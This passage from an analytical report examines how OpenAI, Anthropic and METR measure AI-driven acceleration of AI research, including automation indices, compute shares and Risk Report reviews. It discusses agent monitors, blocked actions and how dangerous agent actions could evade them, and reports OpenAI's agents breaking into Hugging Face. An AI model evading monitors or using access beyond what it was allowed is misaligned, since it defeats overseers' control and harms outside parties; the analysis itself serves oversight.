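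His reading does support the narrower conclusion that, in the first seven months of 2026, OpenAI's agents were far less reliable than they would need to be to do AI research unattended for weeks. They failed or needed help on about one in seven very short tasks. This does not refute the intern claim, since an intern works under direction. Agents that often fail can also still save substantial time. If an agent succeeds in half its attempts at a two-hour task, and its work takes ten minutes to check, it saves its user an average of 50 minutes per attempt.

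### What percentages reveal about computing power

The most useful passage for testing what outsiders can learn covers the weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 20 July OpenAI shut down a service used for training, then restored it with tight restrictions. Computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from scores, dropped sharply. For two weeks, OpenAI also paused this training on its latest models intended for release.

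On 7 August, early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities led to further restrictions on the model. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by another 59.2%. The allocation to other model classes rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline.

OpenAI does not state how much of the total Astra had been using, but anyone can work it out. Let A be the Astra allocation before the restrictions and B the allocation to everything else. The increase in B equals 85% of the fall in A:

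0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

B is therefore about 2.93 times A, which makes Astra's share 1/3.93, or roughly a quarter. If the starting total is 100, the week looked like this:

| Model class | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Astra | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| All others | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

Work on the restricted model fell by more than half, while the total fell by about 2%. The calculation is fairly robust to rounding. If the true offset were 80% instead of 85%, Astra's original share would be 27% and the total would have fallen by 3.2%. With an offset of 90%, the share would be 24% and the fall 1.4%.

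Readers need all three percentages, because the 59.2% and the 17.2% alone would not show whether the total had risen or fallen. If Astra had held a tenth of the chips, the total would have risen by almost 10%, and if it had held half, the total would have fallen by 21%. A company could truthfully announce a 59% cut in work on its most dangerous model and let readers assume a large overall slowdown.

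Readers cannot work out the number of chips from these figures, because the starting total of 100 could stand for a thousand processors or a hundred thousand. The percentages also cover only the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed, so they exclude pretraining (the first stage of training) and the chips that run agents for staff. A quarter may not be Astra's normal share, because the July restrictions had already disrupted the work. Most of the Astra computing power between 20 July and 6 August went to testing safety and security improvements.

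OpenAI calls the pattern "consistent with substitution", a suitably cautious description of one week of data, and adds that researchers described finding other uses for the freed chips. Even so, it is fairly clear that a pause restricting one model moves chips elsewhere unless it also covers total chip use, which outsiders can check only if companies report that total.

### The promise and the November update

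OpenAI wrote in September that companies should be required to track their progress towards RSI publicly, and that even without such a rule "we plan to continue being transparent about our RSI progress". It did not commit to a schedule or a set of metrics. It said its approach would change as its measurements improved, and that it would balance openness against security and protecting proprietary information.

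OpenAI published again 73 days later. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), dated 18 November, groups its evidence into research inputs, process and outputs. Between March and October, the estimated rate at which agents completed tasks on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those of four to eight hours.

Completion rates varied widely by type of job. Agents completed 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, 35% of jobs launching them and 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that serve finished models. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also reports 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments for training and testing models. For broader categories, Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) gives 69% for communication,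 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

With gaps that wide, a change in what people delegate can look like a change in ability. If agents got equal numbers of monitoring jobs and serving-code jobs, they would succeed 52% of the time overall. If monitoring grew to four fifths of the jobs, the same model would succeed 68% of the time. OpenAI warned that such shifts may explain part of its reported gain, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) also notes.

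Use of agents kept climbing. The median researcher's daily spending reached $2,400 in October, about four times the August figure, and the 90th percentile reached $23,000. Running time reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, up from 0.5 in May. Infobae gives the new figure per calendar day, while the 3.1 published in September was per human workday. For staff who work five days a week, 5.7 per calendar day is about 8 per workday, so the comparable rise since August is from 3.1 to roughly 8. The same conversion turns May's 0.5 into 0.7, which fits OpenAI's earlier statement that before June agents ran for less time than people worked.

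OpenAI also tried a new kind of staff survey, which asked what people would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months rather than how productive they felt. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. iXBT reports that there were 101 respondents. If output is proportional to headcount, being indifferent between a full team without the agents and 60% of the team with them implies a productivity uplift of 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The implied uplift is smaller if larger teams have diminishing returns. This is well below the fourfold gain in Anthropic's March poll, although the two surveys cover different companies and Anthropic asked about having no AI at all. The answers are still opinions about a hypothetical trade, but deciding what to give up probably makes people think harder than estimating a multiple does.

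The November report also has evidence about who came up with ideas, which the September token counts could not provide. According to Infobae, pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on the day of the report, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights, and another said his idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training (the later stages that shape a model's behaviour) and safety monitoring credited people with all the main ideas for both models. These are recollections from a few staff, but they concern the part of research that matters most for RSI.

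The closest thing to a measure of overall pace is OpenAI's score on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its frontier has advanced by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, iXBT reports. Epoch AI measures 14 points a year for the whole field since September 2024. OpenAI's rate is 17% higher, but the periods overlap and the two versions of the index may not match, so the comparison is only rough. It does not suggest that the pace has doubled, and neither rate measures how much of the progress came from AI's help with research.

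In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used the new data to put the 80% horizon at an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google, which he says published a similar chart for a single period with its Gemini Argon model. The increase from 15 to 16 minutes does not show a trend, because OpenAI had changed its method and Naam had raised the figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He found that the horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied. Yet unaided success on four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled between March and October, which is the kind of progress that an 80% horizon can fail to show.

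Naam credited OpenAI with setting the standard for transparency and criticised Anthropic for releasing less. Later in November, OpenAI went further when Pachocki published its internal measurements of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model that gives each correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that the figures show little improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a large improvement by GPT-6.2, and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model.

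Outside researchers had asked to see this kind of gap between internal and public models. However, perplexity covers only pretraining. Zvi also points out that scores depend on the test data and on how each developer splits text into tokens, so they are hard to compare across companies. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but judged that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this disadvantage.

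## Anthropic's R&D Automation Index and its two companion measures

On 17 September 2026, eleven days after OpenAI described its own research organisation, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August. The figure appears in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with counts describing how the company monitors its agents and an estimate of how much computing power it gives to safety work. All of these figures are self-reported.

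Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on AI developers to slow down together. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) presents the measures as a way to add detail to that plan, since companies can hardly coordinate their pace if nobody measures it.

Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of the Anthropic Institute wrote the post, and Jack Clark set the research direction, according to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026), a summary for a Korean forum of machine-learning programmers. Anthropic also held a workshop where outside experts looked for weaknesses in the proposed measures. A workshop like this can expose a bad method, but it is a much weaker check than an outsider checking the records behind the numbers.

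### How Anthropic built the index

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, gives the most detailed press description of the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, including documents and messages from Slack, a workplace chat program. It sorted the tasks into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. For illustration, a broad category such as "training runs" might contain a narrower one for diagnosing crashes. The finest categories would cover about 40 sampled tasks each, on average.

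Claude then investigated how Anthropic carries out each kind of task and how much of it AI does. A separate Claude model judged the Automation Level on Epoch AI's scale. The boundary that matters most for the headline figure is between AL3, where a person directs the AI closely, and AL4, where a person only supervises. Anthropic calls these levels "collaborates" and "leads".

Work records are a sensible place to start because staff wrote them to get their work done, not to answer a survey. But they leave out anything nobody wrote down. Two researchers might decide over lunch to abandon a line of work, and the only trace in Slack might be a request to an agent to shut down the experiments. The records would then include the agent's work but not the decision behind it. If people make most of their important decisions by talking, the index will overstate Claude's part in the research.

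If the 378 narrowest categories counted equally, 26% would mean that Claude leads about 98 of them. If Anthropic weighted them by working hours, a few large categories could make up most of the 26%. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and Raj's *AI is now building AI* both report the percentage but not how the categories were weighted.

### What Claude leads and what it doesn't

Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work in August was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so more than 64% was at AL3. On these ratings, the usual arrangement at Anthropic is still an agent doing large parts of a job under a person's close direction, which fits what the company's researchers later told METR.

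News reports have described the 90% figure imprecisely. Ghaffary wrote in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude collaborates with staff on about 90% of their work, but that figure also includes work Claude leads. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) describes it as the share of tasks in which Claude takes part in some way. This understates the claim, because AI also takes part in AL1 and AL2 work.

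It is also easy to read too much into the zero at AL5. According to Raj, Anthropic intends the measurements to show how close the industry is to RSI. But a laboratory where Claude led every task and people only supervised would also score zero at AL5, despite being far closer to RSI than Anthropic was in August. The share at AL4 is therefore the better warning sign for now.

### Why the index can jump when the pace doesn't

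The index measures Claude's share of the work, not how fast the work gets done, although Ghaffary called the 26% figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The index also depends on a boundary between two levels, so it can exaggerate some changes and miss others.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 kinds of task, all the same size, and rates a task AL4 if agents do at least 80% of its steps. At first, agents do 75% of the steps in 26 kinds of task and 50% in the other 74. The laboratory then adopts two new models, one after the other.

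| | At first | After the first new model | After the second new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps that agents do in the 26 kinds of task | 75% | 81% | 99% |
| Steps that agents do in the other 74 | 50% | 53% | 79% |
| Share of work at AL4 | 0% | 26% | 26% |
| Steps left for people, across all tasks | 43.5% | 39.7% | 15.8% |

The first new model raises the index from 0% to 26%. If every human step takes equally long and the agents' steps take no time, people get only about 10% more done than before. With the second model, they get 2.5 times as much done as they did with the first, but the index stays at 26%.

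Real tasks don't divide into countable steps, but the same thing can happen to Anthropic's figure. A new model usually improves at many related tasks at once, so a group of them can cross the boundary in the same month. More than 64% of the work is one level below "leads", so the next jump could be much larger than the last, even if the pace at which Anthropic produces better models changes only modestly. METR assessed that pace directly in October and estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the earlier comparison period. The share of work at AL4 had grown at least 26-fold in six months.

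Agents also change which work a company does. Before the index appeared, a commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that this makes AI's fraction of the work a "relatively useless" quantity. For example, staff might do 100 jobs with an agent's close help, all at AL3, then get a better agent and give it 35 extra jobs that nobody would have bothered with before, such as tidying old code. The agent would then lead 35 of 135 jobs, or 26%, without having taken over any of the original 100. The index does share this weakness with counts of AI-written code, but the commenter's verdict is too harsh, because it is still worth knowing how much of a laboratory's activity runs with little direction.

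The July task list may make this problem worse. If Anthropic also used that list to rate February, it compared how it did the same tasks in both months, much as a price index tracks one basket of goods. That is better than comparing two different sets of tasks, but the list comes from a month when agents were already doing a lot. It may include many tasks that staff rarely did in February and omit others that they had dropped by July. Repeating the calculation with a February task list would show how much the choice of month matters.

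### Claude as the judge

Anthropic calls the index a prototype, and an obvious weakness is that Claude both gathers the evidence about Claude's work and rates it. Using a separate Claude model as the judge gives some protection against a single careless reading, but much less against mistakes that both models tend to make. For example, an agent might report in Slack that it completed an analysis by itself when a researcher had corrected it twice in person, and both models could take the message at face value.

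Fairly small errors at the boundary between AL3 and AL4 would noticeably change the headline figure. Suppose 90% of the work is at AL3 or AL4, and the judge wrongly rates one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4 but never makes the opposite mistake. A published figure of 26% would then correspond to a true figure of about 19%.

The February result limits this criticism. If half of the work had been at AL3 in February and the judge had made the same mistake at the same rate, February's figure would have been at least 5%, but it was below 1%. Errors of this kind could explain most of the rise only if the judge had become much more lenient or if many more tasks had moved close to the boundary, and in the second case Claude's role would still have grown a great deal. The share therefore probably rose substantially, though the exact figure of 26% is less reliable.

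According to Park's summary, outside verification of the index would require a common method and a check on the judge by a third party or another company's model. Another company's model would at least have different tendencies. People could also rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's answers.

Whoever does the checking, a high rate of agreement would not be enough. If two judges each put 26% of tasks at AL4 or above purely at random, they would still agree on whether a task had reached AL4 about 62% of the time:

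0.26² + 0.74² ≈ 0.62

Statisticians therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance. If the two judges actually agreed on 80% of tasks, they would have achieved a little under half of the possible improvement over chance:

(0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.47

That would be a mediocre result for a number that governments might one day rely on, even though "80% agreement" sounds reassuring.

### Counts of agents and blocked actions

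The second measure covers how Anthropic oversees its agents. In August, about 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. According to Infobae, Anthropic tracks coverage, latency and escalation rate. Coverage is the share of the agents' actions that a monitor checks, latency is how long the check takes, and the escalation rate is how often the monitors stop an action or pass it on for closer review.

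An online monitor examines each action before the agent carries it out, and can block or change it. Its coverage on the platform was 100%, and the check usually took seconds. Anthropic analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions from August and found that the monitor had blocked about 1 in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total.

An offline monitor checks the agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the highest-priority cases go to human reviewers, or about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. Infobae also reports that this system picks out between one and two cases per thousand. If that rate describes the same step as the 100,000 transcripts, the monitor checks 50 to 100 million records a week, and people examine roughly one in every one to two million.

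These counts do not show how much bad behaviour gets past the monitors, and full coverage doesn't settle the matter, because a monitor can check an action and wrongly let it through. Some blocked actions will also have been harmless. To estimate the number of dangerous actions that agents attempted, an outsider would need two further figures:

dangerous attempts = blocked actions × share of blocks that were correct / share of dangerous attempts that the monitor blocked

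Suppose half of the 21,000 blocks were correct, so the monitor stopped 10,500 dangerous attempts. If that was 70% of all dangerous attempts, agents made 15,000 and 4,500 went ahead. If it was only 10%, agents made 105,000 and 94,500 went ahead. Anthropic would have published the same counts in both cases.

The counts are no easier to interpret as a trend. If the blocked share fell from 1 in 47,000 to 1 in 94,000, the agents might be behaving better, or they might have found dangerous actions that the monitor doesn't recognise. They might also be making twice as many routine decisions, such as opening files. The 50 cases a week that reach people could reflect how many serious cases there are or how many the reviewers have time to read. If the reviewers' time is the limit, the number could stay at 50 while the agents' behaviour got much worse.

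Anthropic could estimate the missing detection rate with the sabotage tests that Chan and colleagues proposed. Park writes that outside verification here would need both publication of that rate and independent attempts by outsiders to defeat the monitors. METR's exercise at Anthropic found new vulnerabilities, so there is little reason to assume the rate is close to 100%.

According to Infobae, Anthropic says of the counts that individual agents rarely misbehave, but that the consequences of a single decision could grow as automation increases.

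### Safety's share of computing power

The third measure is how Anthropic divides its computing power. From 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety work. The share was about 12% for the AI-driven part of that research. Safety work includes alignment, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and evaluation, according to Infobae.

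Ghaffary describes these results as a range, with 6% to 12% of computing resources going to safety monitoring. They are in fact shares of two different totals, and safety work covers much more than monitoring. Read correctly, the pair gives a little extra information. Let d be the AI-driven share of all the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research. If the AI-driven part belongs to the same total, safety's share of the remaining computing power is

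(6% − 12% × d) / (1 − d)

That share cannot be negative, so d cannot be much above one half. If AI-driven work used 20% of the computing power, safety received 4.5% of the rest. If it used 40%, safety received 2% of the rest.

Safety's share is larger in the AI-driven part, but this doesn't show that Claude prefers safety research or that automation benefits it more than other research. Agents may be better suited to the small experiments common in safety work. The largest training runs, which use enormous numbers of chips to make models more capable, may also count as human-led.

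According to Wheatley, Anthropic argues that computing power is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, and that measuring it could therefore be an important part of any agreement on pace. This is true of total computing power. An inspector can count chips, read electricity meters and compare the results with the company's logs, but these checks would not show what the chips were used for.

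Much of a developer's work serves both safety and capability. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and more useful to customers. A test of a model's hacking ability can reveal danger and show engineers what to improve. The monitors that check 30,000 agents protect the company and also allow it to run more agents. If a laboratory uses 6% of its computing power on projects that are clearly about safety and another 10% on projects that serve both purposes, it could defend reporting any safety share from 6% to 16%.

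A company under pressure to look responsible would be tempted to count generously. Park's requirements for outside verification include publishing the category definitions with the figures and rerunning, on a random sample, the classifier that sorts the work. The rerun would show whether the company had applied its definitions consistently, but readers could judge whether the definitions were reasonable only if they were published.

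A single week is also a poor sample, because large training runs start and stop. Suppose safety work uses 6 units of computing power out of 100, and the company then begins a training run that needs another 100. Safety's share falls to 3%, even though safety work still uses 6 units. A monthly average over a year would smooth out much of this variation.

Raj reports that Anthropic also cautions that safety research can take a lot of people's time without needing as much computing power as frontier training, so the share is an imperfect guide to how much a company cares about safety. This is fair, and the obvious remedy would be to publish the share of staff time as well.

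Shares of computing power also don't reflect changes in how much researchers get from each chip. According to Zvi, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus said in November, in a personal capacity, that gains in computing efficiency seem to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. If capability researchers learned to get twice as much from each chip and safety researchers did not, capability research would pull further ahead while safety's share of computing power stayed at 6%.

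### Publishing again, and persuading other companies

Anthropic plans to publish these measurements regularly, according to Mint. Neither Mint nor Raj mentions a timetable, which makes the pledge weaker than the 90-day reporting that Charnock and colleagues recommend. Anthropic also intends to have its embedded evaluators monitor measures like these, which would let outsiders with access to the underlying data confirm the figures.

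Anthropic expects the numbers to change if developers coordinate to slow down. The September values could then be a baseline for judging whether a slowdown had happened. The August agent counts would be more useful for this than the July safety figure, which is based on only one week.

Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* reports that Anthropic has urged other leading developers to publish similar measurements. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic believes they could reproduce the index with third-party validation. Two companies' results would be comparable only if both companies used the same categories, weights and boundaries between levels. They would also need a judge that treated both companies' models alike, so neither company could rely only on its own model.

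OpenAI has proposed perplexity as a different common standard. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki argues that benchmarks quickly become too easy, while perplexity has stayed informative from GPT-2 to the company's latest models. Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for the disclosure and added, "More than Anthropic did!" Naam had made a similar complaint.

The complaint is fair about the progress of unreleased models, but the two companies measure different things. OpenAI's perplexity figures track how good its models are after pretraining, while Anthropic's index tracks how much of the research AI carries out. If both companies published both measures every quarter, readers could see whether progress sped up after AI took over more of the work. That would not prove automation was the cause, since the supply of chips may have grown in the same months.

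Anthropic keeps replacing its models, so any later edition of the index will have the problem of a changing judge. Suppose that six months after August, a newer Claude puts the AL4 share at 40%. If the same model re-rates the August tasks and gets 33% instead of 26%, then half of the apparent 14-point rise came from the new judge.

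## Anthropic's Risk Reports and METR's reviews of them

Anthropic can decide whether to publish its Automation Index again, but its safety policy commits it to publish a report on the risks from its models every three to six months. Each report must address whether AI has sped up the company's own research past a stated threshold. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic revised it four times between April and July 2026.

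### The acceleration threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, in the version effective from 8 July, describes two ways for the company to reach its threshold for automated AI research. Its models might be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other way is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in "AI aggregate capabilities", compared with both the rate it would expect and the fastest extended rate it has seen without significant AI contributions to the research. "Extended" means over at least three generations of models.
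- It must be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering", as opposed to extra staff, chips or general productivity. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

Suppose Anthropic expected to gain 15 points a year on a capability index, and its fastest sustained rate without much help from AI was 18. The threshold would be 36 points a year, so a rate of 30 would fall short even though it is double what Anthropic expected.

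Because improvements multiply, doubling the rate of progress squares the gain from a year. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, equivalent to a ninefold increase in scale. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). At an acceleration factor of s, a year brings an increase of 9 to the power s, so a factor of 1.5 gives a 27-fold increase.

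The February version of the policy defined the threshold as compressing two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) explains that some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April it specified that it meant progress in AI capabilities. The current wording is clearer about what has to double but harder for outsiders to apply, because it replaces a dated period with the fastest rate Anthropic has observed, which the policy doesn't quantify.

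Anthropic decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. The conditions also set different standards of proof. The company must observe or expect a doubling, but it need only be plausible that AI is responsible for it.

### What happens at the threshold

Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop or slow down, but the company plans to have several protections in place for models this capable. It wants to find unconventional ways to protect its models from the world's best-resourced attackers, to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for problems, and to test systematically for dangerous goals. It also wants its own staff to become better at defeating its safeguards than the outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic started some of this work early and had launched the security projects by April.

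The policy recommends a higher standard for the industry as a whole, under which a developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that neither a hostile state nor the developer's own chief executive could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to that standard on its own.

If a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold and its redactions prevent readers from judging the overall risk, Anthropic must give at least one external reviewer a nearly complete copy and ask for public comments within 30 days. Below the threshold, Anthropic only aims to get such a review, but it must get one if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company alongside its board, requests it. Anthropic therefore has fewer obligations if it concludes that its acceleration factor is 1.9 than if it concludes that the factor is 2.

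Each Risk Report describes Anthropic's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It covers every public model, and any internal model that Anthropic thinks poses much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier ones. Anthropic must present its evidence, describe its protections, say whether it has crossed the threshold and explain why the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, approve the report. At least 200 employees receive it unredacted. In the public version, Anthropic must disclose each redaction and aims to justify it briefly.

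### The February report and its 16 respondents

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026. The most capable model it covered was Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic aimed to weigh its models' capabilities against the protections it had in place. It argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research, and that this was enough to consider the risk from automated research low.

Anthropic's tests could no longer provide much support for that argument, because its models had reached the top of most tests of autonomous work, and a test that a model passes cannot show what the model is unable to do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff instead. On 10 February, it had already acknowledged that ruling out that a model had reached its older research threshold was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

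METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the survey in detail. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Five of the 16 respondents initially chose a higher answer.

Anthropic contacted those five and reported in the model's system card that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The Risk Report then stated that none of the survey participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had not directly answered the question a second time. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. An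 accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer.

One answer out of 16 would not have changed the overall picture. Anthropic's choice of whom to contact is a more serious weakness. Suppose three people had misread the question in a way that overstated the model's capabilities, and three others in a way that understated them. Anthropic spoke only to people with worrying answers, so it would have corrected the first three mistakes and left the other three. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

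The answer options were also too coarse to support the conclusion. A respondent who saw a 45% chance that Opus 4.6 could soon replace a junior researcher would tick the same box as one who saw a 1% chance. The wording may also have influenced the responses, because a label above the key question described abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because AI research can speed up greatly without being fully automated. METR gives the example of AI systems that write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the direction. Anthropic's policy already had a threshold for doubling the pace of progress, but the question about junior researchers did not directly address it.

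### What persuaded METR instead

METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the original report. It was persuaded by its own tests of the model and by months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research.

That second kind of evidence exists only for released models, so a reviewer of an internal model depends much more on the company's own records.

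METR recommended that future surveys offer an answer such as "<1% chance" or let people enter any percentage. It also asked for more respondents, neutral wording, and a description of how long each person had used the model. Finally, it suggested reporting earlier signs of acceleration, such as the growth of algorithmic efficiency and spending on various research inputs.

METR wrote two versions of the review. The updated one assumes Anthropic would supply the missing answer, but METR advises readers to use the original, which assesses the report as METR received it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. METR started work on 6 March and had both versions ready on 27 April. By the time it published them in May, Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

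### METR's developer trials

METR distrusted the staff survey partly because of what it had learned from trials with software developers. The trials independently measure how long work takes with and without AI. Each developer lists tasks in advance, a random draw decides whether AI is allowed for each one, and the developer then records how long each task took.

In the first trial, from February to June 2025, METR (2026) found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI (confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer). METR also found that developers' own estimates of how much AI sped them up could be quite unreliable.

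A second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, which would make them about 1.2 times as fast. But the interval ran from 38% less time to 9% more, so AI could have sped them up a lot, had no effect or slowed them down slightly. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

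METR considers these results unreliable because the people who expected AI to help most were the least willing to work without it. Some developers refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

Holding back tasks can greatly distort a trial's result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts six of them to nine hours each and the other four to three hours each, reducing the total from 100 hours to 66. If the developer submits only the six, the trial will show a saving of 10% instead of 34%.

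Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the slowest, working without AI would look faster than it was. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people pickier. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken.

METR thinks the measured effect is probably a lower bound and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it doesn't claim to know how much more. It is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, fixed tasks that participants cannot choose, and trials in which each person uses AI for all tasks or none. The last design would stop people from keeping particular tasks out of the study, but even more people might refuse to join.

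An AI developer running such a trial on its own staff would face the same difficulty more severely, because its researchers depend on agents more than most programmers do. They may be unwilling to provide the comparison that would correct their own estimates.

### The August report in two versions

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August. The report is 186 pages long and covers February to July, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post by a reader interested mainly in cybersecurity. The post says the rating for automated research was still "low", but Anthropic was less sure of it because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. METR had summarised the February conclusion as "very low", so the rating may have risen.

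Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported that Anthropic had seen signs of acceleration in automated research. It also reported that Anthropic had an internal model it did not plan to release, "Model 2", which appeared more powerful than Mythos. The newsletter writer thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been sceptical of the reports but changed his mind because Anthropic had revealed alarming details it could have kept to itself.

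Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster. In the public version, Anthropic added that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2".

The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

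The two versions are consistent, since a company can believe that a factor is probably below 2 and still think it could be higher. But someone who read only the public sentence could have imagined a factor of 1.3, which would have left Anthropic far from its threshold. According to the private text, the company was almost at the threshold, and there was a real chance that it had already crossed it.

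METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". At 1.97, a company makes two years' worth of progress at the earlier pace in about a year and six days. In the policy's example, scale increases 76-fold in a year at 1.97, compared with 81-fold at exactly double.

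No current measurement is precise enough to distinguish a factor of 1.97 from a factor of 2. The factor is a ratio of two rates, so a small error in either rate can move it above or below 2. If an index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19.7, the factor is 1.97. If the earlier rate was really 9.8 points, the factor is 2.01.

It is also somewhat unclear what the public sentence measured. Benzinga's account compares the speed of Anthropic's research with what it would be without AI, whereas the threshold compares the progress of AI capabilities with an earlier or expected rate. Anthropic had added that distinction to its policy in April.

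Anthropic can redact a Risk Report to comply with the law or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy. Intellectual property is the most likely justification for leaving out a central estimate, but it is a weak one here because publishing a factor close to 2 would not reveal any technique.

### METR's November verdict

On 5 November, 83 days after the report came out, METR published its review of the report's section on automated research. METR concluded that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed the threshold.

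Both judgements can be right, because the threshold is meant to give early warning of danger. A model that helps Anthropic build its successor twice as fast may be unable to cause a catastrophe itself and still leave less time to prepare for the successor.

Ajeya Cotra went further in comments that thezvi quotes. After reading her METR colleagues' work and the policy, she thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. METR's companion assessment supports her, estimating that progress had roughly doubled by October, but it doesn't settle the question. Its baseline was March 2024 to October 2025, and Brinsa notes that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for part of the time before late 2025. If the company had an earlier, faster stretch across three generations of models, crossing the threshold would require doubling that rate instead.

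METR also reviewed the August report's section on the risk that models with unwanted goals might sabotage important work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call that review relatively lightweight in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's access and Anthropic's control over publication varied considerably between the reviews.

| Section reviewed | METR published | Material METR used | Anthropic's control |
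|---|---|---|---|
| February, automated research | May | The report, additional private documents and its own tests | Could redact or veto; did neither |
| August, misalignment | 20 October | Anthropic's internal version of the report only | Could redact or veto; did neither |
| August, automated research | 5 November | The private report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information |

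As METR gained more access, its work included more confidential information. METR could discuss the February survey question by question, but Anthropic's redactions kept much of the best evidence out of the companion assessment.

### Estimates in system cards and the promised analysis

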